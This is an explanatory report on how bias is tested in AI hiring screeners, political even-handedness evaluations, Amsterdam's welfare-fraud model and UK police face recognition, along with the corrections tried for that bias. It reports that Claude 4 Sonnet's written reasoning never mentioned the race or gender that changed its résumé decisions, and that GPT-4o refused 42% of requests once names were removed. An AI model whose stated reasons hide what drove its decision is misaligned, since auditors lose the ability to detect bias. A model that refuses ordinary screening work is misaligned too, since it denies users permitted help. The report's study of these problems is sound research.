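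Ranking can reveal preferences that a yes-or-no question misses. If two candidates are both well above the pass mark, a slight preference changes neither answer but decides who comes first. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example for testers because it measures both direct scores and rankings. Researchers at the University of Washington found that three models ranked White-associated names higher 85% of the time and female-associated names higher only 11% of the time. These figures show how often each group came out ahead, but not by how much. The models were also of a different kind, which converts text into numbers and measures how closely a résumé matches a job description, so they don't follow instructions to be fair. The contrast with Gao and colleagues therefore can't be put down to ranking alone.

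Realistic detail in the prompt can also reveal a racial gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap with a simple prompt that included an instruction against bias. When they added the name, location and culture of a real company, Meta, three leading models favoured Black candidates by six to nine percentage points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the company's language about diversity made little difference.

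The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor reading those explanations one at a time would have found nothing wrong, which is a strong argument for testing in pairs.

Other kinds of context have different effects. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models on advertisements with either competitive or cooperative language. Competitive language lowered the scores of candidates labelled female, and cooperative language partly reversed this. However, the job titles changed along with the language in the main test, and an explicit label is a much more obvious cue than a name. With Indian names, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026)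 found little or no average bias between groups when models had a clear job description to match. An and colleagues also added detailed job advertisements, but the gaps they had found remained. A deployer therefore can't assume that more context will make a system fairer or less fair, and has to run the test with its own prompt.

Sometimes the model writes a summary for someone else to judge. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million four-sentence summaries of résumés, changing only the candidate's name. The three factual sentences hardly varied, but the final sentence, on how well the candidate suited the job, sometimes did. The researchers then had two of the models that had written summaries score the candidates as recruiters. At a pass mark of six out of ten, changing the name reversed 9% to 10% of decisions when the models were given only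 the final sentence, compared with 3% to 6% when they were given the résumé itself. Changing the name did not consistently favour any group.

McNemar's test would miss this kind of instability because the reversals in each direction cancel out. Most of it has little to do with race or gender. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the final sentence, a second run with the same name did too. As an inexpensive safeguard, Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each résumé twice and sending unstable cases to a person. Judges who saw the whole summary reversed only about 4% of decisions, so keeping the facts beside the verdict also helps.

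### Choosing the names

A name can suggest age, income or education as well as race and gender, so a test with only a few names may measure the effect of those other traits. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) took another approach for Japan in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, giving every candidate the surname Sato and choosing 12 pairs of first names whose endings strongly signal gender. Across five models, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale, equivalent to one extra point for about one woman in six. The gap was significant in four of the models.

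That result matches English-language work such as *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024), in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. But the Japanese résumés were converted from the same English-language collection, so the experiment tested Japanese names, prompts and formats more than Japanese careers.

A separate problem is that models may not recognise White names as White. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each version was meant to represent. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A test meant to compare two races may therefore compare a candidate with a clear racial signal to one without. Adding a version with no name would help show whether the model is rewarding one group or penalising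 another.

### From a model to a hiring process

These experiments test models, but employers buy products whose prompts, filters and ranking formulas could remove a model's bias or add to it. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* suggests that tests of open models could approximate the behaviour of proprietary systems. Such tests are therefore useful for deciding what to check, but they are not evidence about a particular product, such as the Workday software now at issue in a discrimination lawsuit.

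*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a representative ranking system built for the study rather than a live product, even though most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They gave the system 100 invented candidates, each in several versions. They included unqualified candidates to see whether a group marker could wrongly promote someone as well as wrongly demote them. Scores and shortlists stayed within the chosen limits for every group. One borderline warning was for the neutral version, which had no group marker, so at least some warnings had causes other than bias. A deployer could run similar pairs through its own installed system if the vendor's contract allows it.

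The design also can't show who gets hired. VoxDev extrapolates from GPT-3.5's scores to about 820,000 White women and 150,000 Black men in the US labour force. This assumes that employers would use those scores with that pass mark and that no later step would change the result. A recruiter may overrule the software, or follow it too readily.

Equal treatment of matched pairs also doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. A screener could ignore names and still reject women more often than men because it marks down career breaks, which a matched pair holds constant. Audits under New York City's hiring law compare actual selection rates, so they can detect such a difference but not its cause.

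### Political even-handedness

Developers also use matched pairs to test for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request to explain why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and the same request about the Republican approach. A grading model then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, for example in depth and quality of evidence. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

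These scores are less objective than the counts in a hiring test. Identical résumés should get the same answer, but essays for opposite sides have to differ, so a grader must judge whether they are equally good. Anthropic's main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the comparison, although the company also checked its grades against those of other models, including GPT-5. Differences of a point or two between the top-scoring models mean little. A model could also score well by refusing both requests, so Anthropic separately reports refusals and how often a model acknowledges opposing views.

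OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts led to the most bias. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles political ones.

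In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On most of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as left-leaning. This study measures how readers perceive a single answer, whereas Anthropic's paired-prompt test measures whether opposing requests get equal help, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

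The issue also affects US government purchasing. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking calls for accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget instructed agencies to put these principles into contracts and to obtain documentation from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, but it did not set a pass mark for any test.

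Supporters of the order point to cases it cites, such as an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Critics reply that the order itself takes a side, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The dispute reflects a disagreement over whether neutrality means giving each side equal help, declining to express opinions, or following the evidence even when it favours one party. Paired prompts measure equal help, so a model that argued equally well for a true claim and a false one could get a perfect score for even-handedness and still fail the government's test of truth-seeking.

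## Tests of bias corrections

When a test finds that a system treats groups differently, the developer or deployer can try to correct the bias by changing the training data, the training process, the pass mark, the instructions or the model's internal workings, or by having a person check each decision. Each correction needs its own test, because it may fail under new conditions or shift the bias onto another group.

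### Before, during and after training

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) sorts corrections for ordinary prediction models by whether they act before, during or after training.

Before training, reweighting makes some past records count for more than others, so that group membership no longer predicts the outcome. Suppose a firm's records cover 600 men, of whom it hired 240, and 400 women, of whom it hired 80. It hired 32% of all applicants. If sex had made no difference, it would have hired 192 men and 128 women. Each hired woman therefore gets a weight of 128/80, or 1.6, and each hired man a weight of 192/240, or 0.8. Rejected women get 0.85 and rejected men 1.13. In the weighted data, the firm hired 32% of each group.

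Reweighting doesn't correct wrong labels. If managers marked capable women as unsuitable, it may be better to predict a different outcome, as researchers did for a US health-care algorithm that had used cost as a stand-in for illness.

A constraint acts during training, which normally searches for the model with the lowest error. The developer can instead have it minimise

error + *w* × gap between groups,

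where *w* is the price of each point of unfairness. Suppose model A has an error of 12% and a gap of 10 points, and model B has an error of 14% and a gap of 2 points. With *w* at 0.1, A scores 13 and B scores 14.2, so training chooses A. With *w* at 0.5, A scores 17 and B scores 15, so it chooses B. A deployer that buys a finished product can rarely use this method.

Group thresholds are applied after training. The deployer keeps the model's scores but sets a different pass mark for each group, so it must know each person's group when it makes the decision.

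### What group thresholds cost

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to set group thresholds that minimise expected loss while meeting either of two fairness targets. Equalised odds, the paper's term for equal error rates, requires those rates to match across groups, while equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates.

Suppose the résumé screener's 1,000 applicants are 500 men and 500 women, 100 people in each group are qualified, and the screener's scores are less accurate for women.

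| Rule | Qualified men passed | Qualified women passed | Unqualified men passed | Unqualified women passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pass mark for everyone | 85 | 75 | 40 | 40 | 88.0% |
| Lower pass mark for women | 85 | 85 | 40 | 80 | 85.0% |
| Higher pass mark for men | 75 | 75 | 25 | 40 | 88.5% |
| Equalised odds, using a lottery | 75 | 75 | 40 | 40 | 87.0% |

Lowering the women's pass mark lets through 10 more qualified women and 40 more unqualified ones, so accuracy falls by three points. Raising the men's pass mark also achieves equal opportunity and slightly increases accuracy, but 10 qualified men lose their places and no woman gains one.

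Equalised odds usually requires some random decisions, because thresholds alone may not equalise both error rates across groups. In this example, the screener could randomly reject 12% of the men who pass and accept 1.3% of the men who fail. Hardt and colleagues instead randomise decisions only for people whose scores fall between two thresholds. Either way, the system can't be more accurate for any group than its scores allow for the group they predict least accurately.

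Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, assuming that a lender makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, equalised odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. With other lending data, the lost profit depends on how much the accuracy of the scores differs between groups.

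### Instructions and internal edits

Group thresholds, which set a separate pass mark for each group, are poorly suited to language models because the gap between groups' scores can change direction with the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black candidates when the prompt described a real company. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that, in small open models, job advertisements with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. A pass mark tuned to one prompt could widen the gap under another.

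The simplest alternative is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Even with these instructions, adding details about Meta to the prompt raised the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, from about 2 percentage points to 11. The gap also varied with the wording of the instruction, and reached 15 points in the worst combination.

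They then edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios that signal different races or genders, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *u*, along which the model represents race or gender.
3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
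4. As the model reads a résumé, move each activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

If texts about Black people average 3 along this direction and texts about white people average 1, the edit sets every applicant's value along it to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than one point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group, such as one for Morehouse, a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the worst-affected model, Gemma-3 12B. Acceptance rates in previously unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. None of these figures measures whether the edited models still chose the best candidates. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions. A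 company that rents a closed model can't edit the model's activations.

Later tests of instructions were no more encouraging. In the Japanese hiring experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, telling the models to ignore names and gender reduced the gap in women's favour only from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, however. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the gap, inevitably, because the male and female versions were then identical. Real résumés contain other clues to gender, such as a women's college or a photograph. Removing names also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests.

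Telling a model to ignore race and gender can narrow the gap between groups but still distort its answers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models given such instructions with the same models when they lacked that information. The instructions reduced most of the bias but moved the answers further from those given without the information, and often made the models more likely to say yes. A tester who measured only the gap between groups would have missed these distortions.

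### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications in Amsterdam, is a well-documented case of a bias correction that worked in testing but failed in use. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together. The evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the methods, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the main article.

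Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to flag fewer people and find more real errors. The city estimated that the model could save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

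The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Because the city saw wrongful investigation as the main harm, it wanted to wrongly flag the same share of every group. These are the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
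| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, in the second row, but against Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, because flags against them were more often wrong. This conflict between fairness measures arises when base rates differ.

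The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked the results without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, who tended instead to wrongly flag Dutch people and women more often.

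The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for.

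In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The two published accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications or were replaced by the model, so the comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the comparison between groups.

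Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed that problem, but the reversal is harder to explain. The weights were based on past cases, so a change in the mix of applicants could have undone the correction. Chance may also have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

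In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Its manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city was returning to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased.

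Critics had objected long before the pilot. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, asked the city to drop the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that balancing the results by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off. He also objected to judging people by data on past behaviour, and suggested using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

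The pilot supports the critics' doubts about reweighting, but it doesn't show that caseworkers are fairer. The Pulitzer Center quotes the consultant Jiahao Chen, who complains that the city never systematically tried to correct caseworkers' bias.

### Human review of biased advice

Many deployers rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people, who chose candidates for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to pick two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse. The table shows how often each group made up the majority of those picked for high-status jobs.

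| Simulated AI advice | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly. The advice often swayed even participants who called it poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

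Participants in this experiment had unusually little reason to reject the AI's advice. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one, and each participant saw too few cases to notice a pattern. The experiment shows that someone who reviews cases one at a time may have no way of noticing the bias, but it doesn't show that people would accept a worse candidate on a biased system's advice.

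*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some had no AI advice. Others had advice from a system that used gender and nationality, or from a "fair" one that didn't, and the researchers told them which they had. The professionals followed both systems equally often. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it in favour of their own preferences.

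Pay may explain some of this. Participants earned more if their chosen applicants performed well, and the system that used gender and nationality was more accurate (about 91% against 85%). Real employers create similar incentives, and in later interviews participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

Overruling the system can also add bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a sentencing study in which race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

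The most favourable evidence comes from recruiters at work. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs handled by Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. Recruiters searching alone produced more gender-balanced lists than the AI did, and recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates produced the most balanced lists. These recruiters had advantages over Wilson's participants because the database hid names, photos and gender, and they could add people the AI had missed. But the recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the job, so differences between jobs may explain some of the result.

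A deployer can test its reviewers by adding recommendations with a known bias to a trial set of cases and counting how many of them the reviewers overturn.

### Levelling down and discrimination law

Some corrections achieve equality by making one group worse off without helping anyone else, which philosophers call levelling down. Raising the men's pass mark in the screener example does this, even though it looks like an improvement when judged by the accuracy figure. Equalised odds can also level down. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that in their credit example it made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would not have defaulted. Amsterdam's measure had the same weakness, because the city could have satisfied it by wrongly investigating more Dutch applicants.

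Hardt and colleagues reply that the rule gives companies a reason to improve their systems. If a system must be equally accurate for everyone, its owner loses money until it collects better data on the group for which the system is least accurate. The argument is reasonable for a lender that builds its own model, but an employer that buys a screener may be unable to improve it. In the meantime, the people refused loans or interviews are also harmed.

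A more direct solution is to set a minimum true positive rate for every group and forbid any correction that lowers another group's rate. The screener would lower the women's pass mark, which would add interviews. This works only if the number of interviews can grow. If it is fixed at 200, giving one applicant an interview means rejecting another, though someone still gains from the change. Testers should report each group's rates before and after a correction, because these cases can all produce the same gap between groups.

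A bias correction may itself be unlawful discrimination. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate pass marks for men and women would therefore probably be illegal in hiring. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better. The court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination.

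Doing nothing also carries a legal risk, because US employment law prohibits neutral rules that have unequal effects unless the employer can justify them. Employers can reduce both risks by correcting the system earlier, for example by collecting better data or choosing the less biased of two equally accurate models. The finished system then applies one rule to everyone. Reweighting is harder to classify, since the developer uses group membership to build the model but not to judge individual applicants. An internal edit may be easier to defend because it aims to make the model ignore race and sex rather than compensate for them.

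A deployer can't tell from a gap in the results which correction is justified. Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending examples with identical statistics. In one, the score relied on a marker of race, such as the language spoken at home, while in the other it relied on income, which directly affected repayment. No test based only on scores, outcomes and group membership could distinguish the two examples, so a deployer also has to examine what the score is based on.

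## Laboratory and field tests of police face recognition

Changing a threshold is often the easiest correction a deployer can make, and tests of police face recognition show how this affects different groups. Testers of these systems have the advantage of knowing for certain who is in each picture. With a résumé screener, people can disagree about who was qualified.

### How the tests work

Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. In a retrospective search, police submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software returns the most similar photographs in a database. In live recognition, cameras scan people walking past, and the software alerts officers when a face matches one on a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for.

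Testers photograph volunteers and add the pictures to a large set of photographs of other people. The identification rate is the share of searches for people in the set that find the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the set that return a match.

A longer list gives more chances for a false match. If each comparison of two different people has a one-in-a-million chance of a match, a search of 2,000 photographs will return a false match about once in 500 searches, and a search of 180,000 will return one in about one search in six. A false positive rate therefore means little without the threshold and the size of the list.

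NIST runs the main US testing programme. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that many of them wrongly matched pairs of Asian or African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces. Missed matches varied less between groups. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matter. In searches of mugshots, African American women had the highest false positive rates, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable gap. Because products differ so much, a police force needs NIST's results for the exact version it plans to use.

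Essex Police instead relied at first on figures from its supplier, Corsight. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) attributes these figures to a 2022 NIST test. The reported false match rates ranged from 0.5 per 1,000 comparisons for white women to 1.1 for Black women. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited.

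Even if correct, these figures are of little use for live recognition because they leave out Asian people and come from a very lenient threshold. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a 2,000-person watchlist would produce false alerts for about 86% of passers-by. National police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, which would require a false match rate of about one in two million for a watchlist of that size.

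### The Police National Database

UK forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm that the database uses. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

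Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But it also returned candidates when the person searched for was not in the database, all of them wrong. A threshold removes most of these wrong candidates.

| Threshold | Identification rate | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
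| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Breaking these errors down by race alone is misleading. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.4% for Black men, compared with 4.0% for Asian people, so nearly all of these errors among Black people involved women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

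The size of the gap also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio is for a setting of 0.80 and is very imprecise, because the rate for white women there corresponds to about one search with a false positive. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the difference between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

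Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but opened a gap in identification rates between ethnic groups. The algorithm found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. In setting the threshold, police are partly choosing between suggesting innocent people as matches and missing guilty ones, and the two errors disadvantage different groups.

A false positive affects the person whose custody photograph the software returns, not the unknown person in the search picture. The two usually belong to the same group, so the mix of search pictures affects which groups the false positives fall on. NPL recalculated its results at 0.70 as if the mix of groups in the search pictures matched national arrest figures. Black women made up 9% of the false top candidates but about 1% of arrests, while white men made up 29% of the false top candidates and 69% of arrests.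 The candidate shares would be different in the real database, because the test database had equal numbers from each group.

Real searches are also harder than NPL's. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and close up, but police often search with CCTV stills. Later research suggests that testing on clear photographs could hide large differences between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found negligible gaps between groups on passport photographs for every system tested. On CCTV stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian and other South and Southeast Asian faces, while European faces had almost none. More accurate systems did not have smaller gaps.

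*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, also found that blur, low resolution and turned heads increased errors most for marginalised race and gender groups. The paper is less clear on false positives, reporting both that they rise when images degrade and that they are most likely when images look ideal.

The real database is also about a hundred times the size of NPL's, so at the same threshold and image quality it would produce many more false positives than the table shows.

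### A stricter threshold, briefly

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published NPL's results. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

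This fall is much larger than NPL's results suggest. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct identifications by only seven percentage points. Poor pictures may explain the difference, because they produce lower scores even for the right person. Or many of the lost matches may have been wrong. The case for reversing the order depends on which explanation is correct, and the police could investigate by checking a sample of old searches with known outcomes.

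The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office reports that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In NPL's tests, the identification rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, which suggests that the police use a threshold at which the gaps between groups are large.

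In response to the findings, the Home Office said that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It pointed out that a trained operator and an investigator must check every possible match, and that officers must look for other evidence before acting. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

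The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, cast doubt on those safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some made too few enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the match. Inspectors also found that users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Human review can reduce the harm from a biased system only if reviewers know what to check.

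The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested with the same volunteers. The Home Office says the new algorithm can run at settings with no significant variation between groups, and planned to try it in operation in early 2026. The setting will matter as much as the product, because the Cognitec algorithm also had thresholds at which false positives nearly disappeared.

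Updating Cognitec's software may have been an alternative to replacing it. The database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions were more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). NPL's results can't confirm that, since they cover only the old version. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) announced legislation that would create an independent watchdog for police use of such technologies.

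### The laboratory test of the Essex system

Essex Police began using Corsight's live facial recognition in August 2024. The force later commissioned two independent studies, whose results appeared to conflict. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test on recorded video. In the summer of 2022, the same 401 volunteers had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among crowds of passers-by. NPL replayed the video through Corsight's software and compared the faces with a watchlist of 180,000.

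| Threshold | Identification rate | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.4% | 0.30% | 3.27% | 6.98% | 10.24% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At a threshold of 55, which Essex uses, NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups in either kind of error and judged the algorithm equitable. It reached the same conclusion at 63, where there were no false alerts.

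The lack of a significant difference in false alerts between groups at a threshold of 55 is weak evidence of equal treatment. There were only seven false alerts, from three people, so no realistic difference could have been significant. The pattern was the same at lower thresholds, where the differences were significant. The absence of false alerts at 63 is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each person's ten walks tend to give the same result, the 60 Black women in the test count as little more than 60 trials, and by the rule of three their true false alert rate could be as high as 5%.

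However, these rates are for a very large watchlist. Essex's watchlist has about 2,000 people, which should cut false alerts roughly ninetyfold. Even a rate of 5% would then fall to about one in 1,800, which is within the national guidance. The evidence that false alerts are rare is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are equally common in every group.

NPL's definition of "equitable" allows a significant gap between groups if the group with the most false alerts has fewer than one per 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 50, the algorithm fails with a watchlist of 18,000 people, because Black women would have about one false alert per 375 faces. It passes with a watchlist of 1,800, although the ratio between the groups' false alert rates is the same.

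The software correctly identified Black men most often (94.3%) and white men least often (86.5%). NPL compared all six groups of race and sex and found a difference that chance could explain. But the gap between Black men and white men is about three times its standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce, even after allowing for the choice of the two most extreme groups. The weather and location may account for some of the gap. More Black volunteers took part on the day with the highest identification rate (93%) than on the other days, one of which had a rate of 84%.

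### The street test

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system in Essex. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past police vans running live facial recognition in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than those from other ethnic groups. Jennings puts the difference between Black and white participants at about ten people in every 100.

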